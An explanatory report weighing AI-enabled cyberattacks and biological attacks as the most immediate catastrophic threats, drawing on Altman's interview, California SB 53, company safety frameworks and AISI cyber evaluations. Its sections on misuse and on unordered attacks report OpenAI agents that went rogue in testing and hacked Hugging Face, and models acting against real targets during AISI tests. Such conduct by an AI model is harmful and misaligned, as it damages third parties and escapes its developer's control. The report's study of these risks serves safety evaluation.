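# AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological attacks: the case for treating them as the most immediate catastrophic threats, and the joint defences proposed

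## The claim and the terms needed to follow it

AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological attacks are attacks carried out with the help of an AI model, which might, for instance, find a way into a hospital's computer network or help someone make an organism that causes disease. In an interview reported by the US news outlet Axios (2026) on 6 April 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, named them as the two most immediate threats from advanced AI.

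"Two most immediate threats" is Axios's paraphrase. Altman's own words in the video of the interview, Axios's *OpenAI's warning*, are looser. Axios co-founder Mike Allen asked him what the next generation of models would be able to do. After some talk of scientific discovery and programming, Altman turned to "the scary side". He said the main areas OpenAI tracks in its preparedness framework, its policy for spotting dangerous abilities in its models, are cybersecurity and biology, then added "let me stop at those two". He took the pair from OpenAI's existing checklist and never weighed it against every other danger in the interview. Still, a later answer gives the ranking some support. When Allen asked which gap needed closing that year, Altman named cybersecurity, called biosecurity "another really important one", and said the economic proposals could perhaps wait a little longer.

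Altman's two warnings have different timeframes. He expected significant cyber threats within the next year (by April 2027) that someone would have to mitigate. Allen then remarked that people at AI companies had been telling Axios a "world-shaking" cyberattack could come in 2026. "I think that's totally possible," Altman replied. The word "world-shaking" was Allen's, and Altman called such an attack possible without predicting one.

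Altman thought that a few companies he considered responsible could keep biological misuse in check as long as the strongest models stayed with them. He worried that models anyone can download would become very good at biology, and that terrorist groups would use them to try to create new pathogens (organisms that cause disease). He gave no date for this but said it was "not that far away". He also called it "no longer a theoretical thing", then corrected himself to say it would not be theoretical for much longer.

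Axios also listed other dangers, including widespread job loss, social upheaval and machines that people cannot control. Altman did not say that any of these was a smaller danger. "Immediate" describes what arrives first, so someone could consistently believe that cyberattacks will come soonest and that losing control of AI would be worse.

On the day the interview appeared, OpenAI published a 13-page policy paper, which OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) introduced as a starting point for discussion. Much of the paper concerns the economy, including a public wealth fund, taxes on automated labour and trials of a 32-hour week at full pay. A passage on risk, quoted in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Welcome to the Machine*, mentions economic disruption, then misuse in cybersecurity and biology, then the loss of alignment or control, but does not rank them.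 (Alignment means that an AI system pursues the goals its makers intend.) In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) put cyber offence and biological misuse at the front of its list, ahead of autonomy and alignment. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, quoted the economist Lucia Velasco, who called OpenAI "the most interested party" in how the conversation turns out. That interest is a reason to check the ranking against evidence from people outside the company, but not to dismiss it.

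### Models, and what their makers can control

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Someone who asks the newest paid version of ChatGPT to explain a tax form is using one. California's law on frontier models, discussed below, defines them as models whose developers used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train them, including any later rounds of training. The law uses computing power as a stand-in for ability, which is harder to measure in advance.

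Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns a question into an answer. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can see what customers ask and cut them off. Anyone can download and run an *open-weight model* beyond the developer's control, and the developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Altman was referring to such models when he spoke of "open source models" that are very good at biology.

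*Safeguards* are the measures that limit misuse of a model: training it to refuse certain requests, automatically filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts and banning some of them. Most of these measures work only if people use the model through the developer. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine, the developer cannot see their requests and has no account to ban. This is why Altman tied his biological warning to open models.

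Most of the relevant abilities are *dual-use*, meaning useful both for legitimate work and for causing harm, so refusing everything that sounds dangerous would also block legitimate work. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), published later in April, says that the capabilities that help defenders find weaknesses and respond faster also help malicious actors attack on a larger scale and with less skill. In biology, Altman expected the same advances that could enable attacks to cure "a bunch of diseases".

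The relevant measure for misuse is therefore *uplift*, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the other resources available to them. Suppose two equally inexperienced cooks attempt the same dinner, one with an AI model and the other with a cookbook and a search engine. The uplift is how much better the first cook's dinner turns out. Even a flawless answer from a model provides no uplift if the person could have found it on the first page of search results, while a patchy one can provide a lot if the person would otherwise have been stuck.

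Three more terms come from computer security. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An *exploit* is a working method of using that flaw to break into or disrupt a system. A *patch* is a software change that removes the vulnerability, but it protects a system only once it is installed there. Much of the argument about AI and cyberattacks concerns the time between somebody finding a flaw and the last user installing the patch.

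### How large a catastrophe has to be

People use "catastrophic" loosely, so this report borrows a definition that includes numbers from California's Senate Bill 53, enacted on 29 September 2025. The law places reporting duties on companies that develop frontier models. Its text, available as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, defines a "catastrophic risk" in two parts.

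One part is about the size of the harm. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, with the harm arising "from a single incident".

The other part is about what the model does in that incident. It must do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
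- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The legislature also excluded risks from information that a model gives out if the information is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from another source. This is roughly the idea of uplift in legal language.

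No event that predates frontier models can meet the second half of this definition. The size test still applies to any event, and a few that did not involve AI show how demanding it is.

On 27 June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a piece of malicious software, to cripple Ukrainian banks, firms and government bodies. It spread to at least 64 countries. The shipping company Maersk had to halt operations, and the drug maker Merck could not supply vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control. *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, puts the damage at an estimated $10 billion and calls NotPetya the worst cyberattack ever. A magazine list of the losses, carried by Zinio, attributes that estimate to the White House. Its figures for six of the largest victims, from $870 million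 at Merck to $129 million at the consumer-goods maker Reckitt Benckiser, add up to about $2.3 billion.

The law counts damage to property, and much of what NotPetya cost was lost business. *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) found that the damage spread from the firms directly hit to their customers, amplifying the initial drop in profits fourfold. A customer's lost profit is not obviously property damage, and it is unclear how much of the $10 billion is lost profit of this kind. However, in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division ruled on Merck's insurance claim and wrote that the attack, which infected over 40,000 of the company's machines, "caused property damage". Merck's policies expressly treated corrupted data and software as physical loss, so the ruling does not settle what "property"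 means in California, but SB 53 defines it broadly, as "tangible or intangible". Little more than a tenth of the $10 billion has to qualify, so NotPetya very probably meets the financial threshold. It does not meet the threshold for deaths and injuries, because the court noted that there was no evidence of either.

In October 2020, the University of Vermont Medical Center was hit by ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to restore them. The hospital's president, Leffler, told Congress in *Written testimony* (2023) that staff had to wipe and rebuild more than 1,300 servers and clean over 5,000 computers and laptops. The servers alone took a month of round-the-clock work. Doctors went back to paper, and administrators carried test results from the laboratory to the wards. Some patients' chemotherapy and radiation treatment was delayed, and others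 waited weeks to learn whether a biopsy was malignant, according to VTDigger's *Ransomware downed UVM Medical Center systems but no payment made* (2020). The attack cost $65 million, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Harder than the pandemic, by far* reported from the hearing.

The attack was a disaster for the people involved, but it falls far short of the threshold. Even if every dollar counted as property damage, $65 million is about a fifteenth of the $1 billion required, and Leffler reported no deaths. Delayed cancer treatment can do serious harm that nobody records as an injury from a cyberattack, so the true harm may be greater than the accounts suggest, but nothing in them points to more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt. The hospital also cut its connections quickly enough to keep the malware out of the other five hospitals in its network. If the same attack had reached sixteen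 hospitals at the same cost to each, the total would have passed $1 billion. The Vermont attack differs from NotPetya mainly in that its malware reached fewer organisations.

A pandemic exceeds the threshold of 50 casualties on deaths alone, and by so much that the uncertainty in the count hardly matters. The World Health Organization's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that 22.1 million more people died in 2020–2023 than earlier trends would have predicted, compared with 7.0 million reported deaths from COVID-19. The larger figure includes deaths that countries failed to attribute to the virus and deaths from overstretched health care. Even the smaller figure is 140,000 times the threshold. COVID-19 is an example of scale only, and its origin is irrelevant here. If someone started a pandemic by releasing a pathogen, all the deaths would result from that one release. But a biological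 attack with an agent that does not spread from person to person could easily cause fewer than 50 casualties.

The legal threshold puts NotPetya, which caused no deaths that the court knew of, in the same class as an event that killed millions. It keeps ordinary crime out of the discussion but doesn't help compare the events above it. Cyberattacks have met the threshold through financial losses, while a biological attack would most likely meet it through deaths and could far exceed it.

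### Misuse, and harm that nobody asked for

A person can deliberately use an AI model to do damage. An AI system can also do damage that no user requested, because it pursues a task in ways its makers did not intend or escapes their control. California's legislature cited both in its reasons for SB 53, which refer to catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions".

Altman's biological warning in April was about misuse, in which a terrorist group uses a model to help it obtain a pathogen. Cyberattacks can result from misuse or from AI systems acting on their own. In September 2026 Axios (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI's own agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had gone rogue during testing and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, without a criminal directing them. Altman told Axios that he would not read too much into one incident, but that caution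 was "extremely warranted" given how fast the models were improving, and that he expected progress on alignment and safety to set the pace of OpenAI's work from then on. The incident belongs under both cyberattacks and machines that people cannot control, though in April Altman might have put such an event under just one of them.

SB 53 applies this distinction unevenly. Its clause on weapons covers a model that helps a human, but its clause on cyberattacks covers only a model acting without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who directed a frontier model step by step through an attack on the scale of NotPetya would seem to fall outside the cyberattack clause, although most people picture something close to this when they hear "AI-enabled cyberattack".

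This difference determines which defences work. Vetting customers and banning accounts can stop a malicious user, but not an agent that misbehaves in its own developer's tests. In that case, the developer has to limit what the agent can access and detect when it misbehaves. Patching helps in both cases because neither a criminal nor a misbehaving agent can exploit a flaw that has been fixed.

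## Why cyberattacks and biological attacks are ranked first

The most immediate threat may not be the most likely to end in catastrophe, the most damaging, or the most deserving of attention. Suppose one kind of attack kills ten people every year, while another has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing a million. The first is more immediate and more likely, but the second is more damaging when it happens and kills more people on average, at 1,000 a year.

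Those numbers are invented, but they roughly reflect how cyberattacks and biological attacks differ. Criminals break into computer networks all the time, and most victims recover. The University of Vermont Medical Center rebuilt its servers in a month, and both Maersk and Merck survived NotPetya. Biological attacks are rare, and many would harm few people, but the worst could start a pandemic, and the deaths could not be reversed the way damage to a network often can.

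Cyberattacks and biological attacks are at the top of Altman's list for different reasons. He expected serious cyberattacks within a year. He gave no date for a biological attack, which belongs beside cyberattacks mainly because its worst case is much worse.

Judging which threat is most important also requires judging what effort can achieve. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists the criteria the company uses to choose which dangers to concentrate on. The first is expected damage, the probability of each harm times its size. Another is whether AI clearly adds to the risk. The company also gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. This last criterion counts against both threats, since biological attacks have been rare and cyberattacks have killed few people,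 so the case for either one depends on AI changing that pattern.

Anthropic also considers how much warning a threat gives, and favours prevention where warning is hard to get. A rise in small, AI-assisted break-ins would probably precede a very large one, but the first successful release of a pandemic pathogen could itself be the catastrophe.

### The argument in five premises

Altman did not lay out a formal argument, but the case for his ranking needs something like these premises:

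1. Frontier models can already give attackers material help, or soon will.
2. There are people who would use that help to do serious harm.
3. The ability spreads quickly beyond the companies that first develop it.
4. Defences adapt slowly.
5. The damage could be catastrophic.

The threat requires capable models, willing attackers and the possibility of catastrophic damage. It is urgent because the ability to attack spreads quickly and defence is slow. If a few careful companies could keep that ability to themselves, their own safeguards would provide much of the protection. Altman believed this was true of biology as long as the strongest models stayed in a few hands.

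The best evidence on whether AI materially helps attackers comes from experiments that directly measure how much better people do with a model than without one. For cyberattacks, a simpler test is to have a model attempt a whole attack on a simulated network by itself. A model cannot do physical laboratory work unaided, so a high score on a written biology exam is weak evidence until people who use the model also do better in the laboratory. The premise that AI provides material help would fail if people with a frontier model kept doing no better than people with a search engine and a textbook, even as models improved.

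Cyberattacks clearly have willing attackers, since ransomware is an established criminal business. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations and biological misuse. However, an attempt to misuse a chatbot is far from a workable plot, and Anthropic can detect misuse only by its own customers.

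A little evidence points the other way. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's filters for dangerous biology requests were switched off for contractors who rate its models' answers. About 50,000 contractors had some 133 million exchanges with the models in that time. Anthropic searched the transcripts it had kept and, apart from authorised safety testing, found no worrying misuse in the 62 that the search flagged. These were paid workers whom outside firms had vetted, so the result is weak evidence about terrorists. It does suggest that dangerous intent in biology is rare among ordinary users, but the premise holds even if only a few people have such intent.

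One premise of the ranking is that defence is slower than attack. For software, this means attackers can exploit a flaw before defenders find it, fix it and get the patch installed. If AI shortens the defenders' time more than the attackers', the premise fails and software could end up safer than before. For biology, the premise is that an outbreak can spread faster than people can detect it and produce vaccines or treatments. Google DeepMind's safety policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), cites the difficulty of building defences against certain chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but says automated defence and adaptation by society could limit the harm from cyberattacks if a model's weights leaked. On that reasoning, the premise is stronger for biology.

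One premise of the ranking is that AI-enabled attacks could cause catastrophic damage. NotPetya and COVID-19 show that harm on this scale is possible without AI, so supporters of the ranking need evidence that AI makes such events more likely or larger. The premise would fail for cyberattacks if AI led to many more small ransomware attacks but no larger ones, because the result would be expensive crime rather than a catastrophe. It would fail for biological attacks if AI helped attackers only with agents that can't spread from person to person.

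### How fast the ability spreads

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured the spread of cyber abilities in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (mid-2026). AISI gave the same tests to open-weight models and to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. It then worked out how long before each open-weight model's release a closed model had performed about as well. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model on cyber tasks when it was released.

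AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular security skill. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest require more than ten years in the field. Each model got five attempts at every task. The second was a set of cyber ranges, simulated computer networks on which a model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI gave the most detail for a range with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack, which it estimated would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model generally got ten attempts at this range.

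| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag | Cost, open vs closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 vs $15.17 per task |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months | $46 vs $85 per run |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 vs $12.50 per task |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | none; below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months | $1.19 per run (open only) |

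The costs per task cover only tasks that both models solved every time. They are based on advertised prices, and AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so real costs may differ.

AISI's headline figure is that open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months. That figure describes GLM-5.2, the better of the two models tested. DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on the simulated network, where it did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier even when it was new. AISI's internal tests had put the lag at 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The gap has probably narrowed, but the two ranges overlap and the newer one is based on two models.

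The measurement has other weaknesses. Only 8 of the 70 narrow tasks were at expert level, although the closest closed models stayed the same when AISI repeated the comparison with all 96 of its tasks and a much higher limit on text per task. The ranges had no active defenders. AISI also treats the ranges as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them, and when a model stalled partway through an attack, the researchers could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan. The researchers also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

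Measuring the lag in months also doesn't show how much changed in that time. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the leading closed models nearly completed the 32-step attack on which GLM-5.2 stalled.

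If the 4-to-7-month lag held, open-weight models would have matched the April models between August and November 2026, though AISI said its result did not predict this. An August post on rud.is called GLM 5.3 "equally capable" to Anthropic's later Mythos 5, but labelled this an opinion and gave no test results. A new AISI measurement would be much better evidence. If it showed open-weight models a year or more behind the April models, the premise would be doubtful.

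AISI notes that users of an open-weight model can remove the safeguards its developer trained in, and that these safeguards barely interfered with AISI's own tests. It sees open-weight models' lag behind the best closed models as time for defenders with access to the closed models to find and fix weaknesses. AISI also lists benefits of open-weight models, including privacy, low cost and safety research that needs access to the weights.

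The price of using a model also matters, and it has been falling fast, though estimates of the rate differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that estimated prices fell 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another that found a 24.5-fold fall on one mathematics test but only about 3-fold on a harder one.

If the price of hacking fell 10-fold a year, the low end of the first study's range, a run on AISI's simulated network that cost $85 one year would cost $8.50 the next. Cheap runs help an attacker who wants to try thousands of targets, but they help much less with a biological attack, where the main costs are likely to be equipment, materials and skilled people.

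The evidence on the spread of AI abilities is also thinner for biology, and AISI warned against extending its cyber result to other abilities. *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, a review by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several general tests, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. This is only indirect evidence, because answering science questions is very different from growing a pathogen.

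A model's abilities can spread even if nobody chooses to publish it. Attackers might steal the weights, and Anthropic said in February that its protections were not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or nation-states with the most advanced methods. A rival could also train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, a method called distillation. The rud.is post reports that Anthropic tested its defences against distillation and found that they clearly reduced the copying model's gains in cyber offence and programming, but had mixed results in biology.

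### What the companies have promised to watch for

Many AI developers have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or withhold a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the independent evaluator METR, compares twelve of these frameworks.

The table below lists the main thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective 8 July 2026) and Google DeepMind's framework of 17 April 2026. OpenAI has a High level and, above it, a Critical level. The wording of its Critical level for cyberattacks comes from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) and refers to "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker does not yet know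 about.

| Company | Biological threshold | Cyber threshold | Other dangers it tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Covers abilities that "reduce barriers to creating and using biological or chemical weapons" | Critical: without human help, finds and builds working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal | AI that improves AI |
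| Anthropic | Known weapons: can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could be catastrophic. New weapons: can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing weapons as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | None | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale"; also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cause additional expected harm on the same scale | Harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |

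Biology is the only area of weapons or misuse risk for which all three companies have a threshold. Each also tracks AI that speeds up AI research, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind track misalignment.

The thresholds are hard to compare, partly because uplift depends on what the attacker would otherwise have used. Google DeepMind measures uplift against a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic compares its models with the best models available in 2023. A model could therefore give a lot of uplift by either company's standard while adding little to what people can already get from a rival's model.

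*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework's April 2025 version, called the High level for cyberattacks vague and warned that AI could massively help human hackers before it "automates" anything. It described the Critical level as extremely high. Sixteen months later, OpenAI announced that, based on preliminary findings, it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level. The company had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, only High.

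The most striking difference between the three is that Anthropic has no cyber threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called the omission "odd, even now", but acknowledged an argument for it, that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own. That argument fits the criteria in Anthropic's February report. It also conflicts with Altman's ranking, at least if the ranking is about catastrophe, because Anthropic, a leading developer, does not treat cyberattacks as a top-tier danger in its main safety policy.

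Anthropic does treat cyberattacks as a catastrophic risk elsewhere. The separate framework it published to comply with California's SB 53 covers cyber offence, and its June policy proposal (Anthropic, 2026) lists offensive cyber operations among four categories of catastrophic risk that developers should have to test for. The omission looks more like a decision about where to concentrate effort than a judgement that the threat is minor.

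OpenAI's choice of categories also depends partly on how well each danger can be measured, not just on its size. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes a second list, called Research Categories, for dangers that the company does not yet understand well or cannot yet test properly. This list includes models that copy themselves or get round safety mechanisms. Altman therefore took the first two items he named from a list that already favoured dangers people know how to measure.

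### Objections to the ranking

Some critics think AI companies gain from frightening people. The New Republic's *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI a Makeover to Woo Democrats* argued in April that talk of superintelligence and "roving hackbots" works as a strange kind of marketing, because a product that could bring down civilisation sounds very powerful. Altman's biological warning raises a more specific worry because it was about open models, which compete with the ones OpenAI sells, so a policy restricting them would help his company.

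The companies do have a marketing motive, but we can't infer from it whether their warnings are false. If the warnings were mainly marketing, outside testers should find much less than the companies describe. That hasn't happened with cyberattacks. AISI, which has no model to sell, found that the April models made some of the biggest jumps it had recorded, and it measured the open-weight lag itself. The suspicion is more plausible in biology, where Altman's claim about open models goes beyond anything AISI measured.

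Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, made a related charge that OpenAI's April policy paper was a way to avoid regulation. Goldman reported that he described it on X as "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He complained that the paper proposed huge changes to society that would never happen without hard political work, and he saw little sign that OpenAI would do that work. Soribel Feliz, a former US Senate adviser on AI, said the Senate had heard most of the paper's ideas in 2023 and 2024.

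Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI was kinder about the content of OpenAI's policy paper. He liked its proposals for audits and incident reporting, but pointed out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was the biggest donor to a political group campaigning against the sponsor of New York's AI safety law. These criticisms are good reason to watch what OpenAI lobbies for. They have very little bearing on whether cyberattacks and biological attacks are the nearest dangers, so someone could think the paper was empty and still accept the ranking.

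Some people would rank loss of control first. The 2025 commentary on OpenAI's framework called biological and cyber misuse "relatively low-stakes", at least for models that people use through the developer's own service. It argued that misuse would probably start small, and that the developer could withdraw the model once someone noticed. This is a good argument about closed models and cyberattacks. It fails for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw, and it is weak for biology, where a small incident may not come before a large one.

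Anthropic's ratings give some support to each side. In February it rated the risk from new chemical and biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty, and the risk from its other three main dangers as very low. By August it had raised its rating for misalignment to low as well. These ratings cover the risk that models at the time posed after safeguards, so they don't establish which danger will be worse in a few years.

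Someone who cares most about present harms could object to the word "immediate", because the harm AI is already doing, such as through scams or by encouraging a vulnerable person's delusions, is more immediate than any forecast harm. That is literally correct, and Altman's claim makes sense only as a ranking of threats that could become catastrophic. Anthropic defends its own narrow focus by saying that it works on problems such as self-harm and risks to children in other programmes, and argues that concentrating on a few catastrophic risks produces better safeguards than spreading the same effort over many. That is a reason to list catastrophes separately, though ransomware belongs both on that list and among present harms. It doesn't show that catastrophes should get more money or attention than the harms people are suffering now.

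### When nobody ordered the attack

The intrusion at Hugging Face is hard to place in a ranking that separates cyberattacks from loss of control. No person directed OpenAI's agents to attack the company, so the incident was both a cyberattack on Hugging Face and a failure by OpenAI to control its model.

Anthropic classified similar events by their cause. Its August report has no chapter on cyberattacks, but Anthropic raised its misalignment rating mainly because models had acted against real targets on the internet during AISI security tests. According to the rud.is post, Anthropic thought its formal arguments probably still supported the lower rating, but raised the rating as a precaution. thezvi also treated the Hugging Face intrusion as misalignment, but criticised Anthropic's definition of that threat for focusing on models that set out to cause harm. He thought much of the damage at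 OpenAI was incidental to what the agents were trying to do.

An intrusion that nobody ordered belongs under both headings, but it supports only one of the ranking's premises, that models can carry out real attacks. It is not evidence about malicious people, and it shows that the argument sometimes doesn't need them, because a capable model pursuing the wrong task can carry out an attack by itself. It also weakens the idea that loss of control is a problem for later. If such an intrusion counts as a loss of control, then a small one happened in the same year as the cyberattacks Altman was warning about.

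## What tests show about AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks

The Hugging Face intrusion was not designed as an experiment, so it is poor evidence of how often a model would succeed, how much human help it would need or what kind of network would keep it out. Testers study those questions by giving a model a target and a goal, leaving it to work alone and counting its successes. They use isolated security tasks, cyber ranges and searches for flaws in real software, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

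*Isolated security tasks*, such as the 70 narrow tasks that AISI gave to open-weight models, test skills like working out what an unfamiliar program does. In the usual format, called capture the flag, the tester hides a short piece of text in a small computer system, and the model has to find and exploit a weakness to read it. Each task has a clear right answer, so testers can run it repeatedly and measure how long human experts take to solve it. But a real attack on a company can take dozens of steps across many machines, and a model that can do each step might still fail to combine them into a complete attack.

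*Cyber ranges* are simulated networks used to test whether a model can carry out an attack, and the result depends heavily on what the designers put in them. AISI's early ranges had a planted route in and nobody defending them, so a model that completed one had shown only that it could take over a small, badly protected network.

*Searches for flaws in real software* use targets that nobody has simplified. In a two-week exercise, staff at AISI had frontier models look for faulty settings in a test copy of the institute's own research platform. They found and fixed several, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users. Such results are realistic but hard to score, because nobody knows how many flaws a system contains. A model that finds none may have searched poorly or may have had nothing to find. The number found also rises with the money and staff time spent on the search.

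### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level tasks. A year later Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", the 32-step range on which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 later stalled. The model starts inside the network without login details and must reach a protected database. Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

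Mythos Preview failed on AISI's other range at the time, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system (the computers that run physical machinery). It got stuck on the ordinary office computers it had to get through first, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. The table combines AISI's April results with those in its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

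| Model | Expert-level tasks | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 73%, later given as 68.6% | 3 of 10 | not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | no separate figure | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 | not completed |

AISI reported an expert-level score of 73% for Mythos Preview in April and 68.6% in its later comparison with GPT-5.5. Neither AISI's April post nor The Decoder explains the change. The newer version of the model is probably not the reason, because it was stronger, and the lower score appeared beside the original result of 3 in 10. AISI may have changed its tasks between the two reports. It did so later, using 95 tasks when it tested GPT-5.5 and 96 when it tested open-weight models.

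Chance could also account for much of the difference. All the expert-level percentages in the two reports are consistent with 105 attempts, five at each of 21 tasks. If so, Mythos Preview's two scores represent 77 and 72 successes. A difference of five is small when the same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. These scores therefore don't reliably show that either company's model was better at isolated tasks.

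Ten attempts at a range is an even smaller sample. If two models each had a 45% chance of success on every attempt, their totals would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The rise from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones is therefore weak evidence of improvement by itself. The improvement is more convincing because the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

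According to The Decoder, AISI attributes these gains to general progress in programming, reasoning and working independently, not to special training in hacking. If that is right, a developer can't easily improve its models at ordinary software work without also making them better at hacking.

Neither range penalised a model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access to them. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

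### How the testers' budget changes the score

Models read and write text in pieces called tokens, which are often shorter than a word. Testers limit how many tokens a model may use on each attempt because tokens cost money. Older models tended to get stuck early, so a higher limit mostly prolonged their failed attempts.

That changed with models released around November 2025. AISI and Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, each gave older and newer models many more tokens than usual and found that the newer ones could make good use of 10 to 50 times the typical allowance. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of its tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

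Each doubling of the token allowance added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds a little over 5 points. To gain the next 5 points, the tester would have to pay for 100 million tokens, so further gains of the same size quickly become very expensive.

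An attempt with 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60, which is still little by the standards of organised crime. Irregular suggests dividing the cost of all the attempts by the number of successes. If ten attempts at $10 each produced three successes, each success would cost about $33. This is a fair measure of an attacker's costs on a test range, where a failed attempt only wastes money, but on a real network it may also alert the defenders.

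A low score can mean that a model lacks the ability or that the tester stopped too soon. AISI ran The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit.

### The cyber time horizon

AISI also measures progress by the length of the security tasks that models can complete, based on how long a human expert needs for them. A model's *cyber time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, which AISI sets at 80%. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble AISI's own and the model gets 2.5 million tokens for each.

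In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Something that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year:

- Doubling every 8 months gives 2^1.5, or about 2.8-fold growth a year.
- Doubling every 4.7 months gives 2^2.55, or about 5.9-fold growth a year.

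A modest difference in doubling time soon leads to a large difference in what models are forecast to do. Starting from 16-minute tasks, the slower rate would lead to 45-minute tasks after one year and tasks of just over two hours after two years. The faster rate would lead to 94-minute tasks after one year and tasks of just over nine hours after two.

AISI fitted its exponential curve to a small number of past models, and later models may not follow it. AISI says the curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. By the time AISI published, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were already well above both trends, and it couldn't tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of faster growth.

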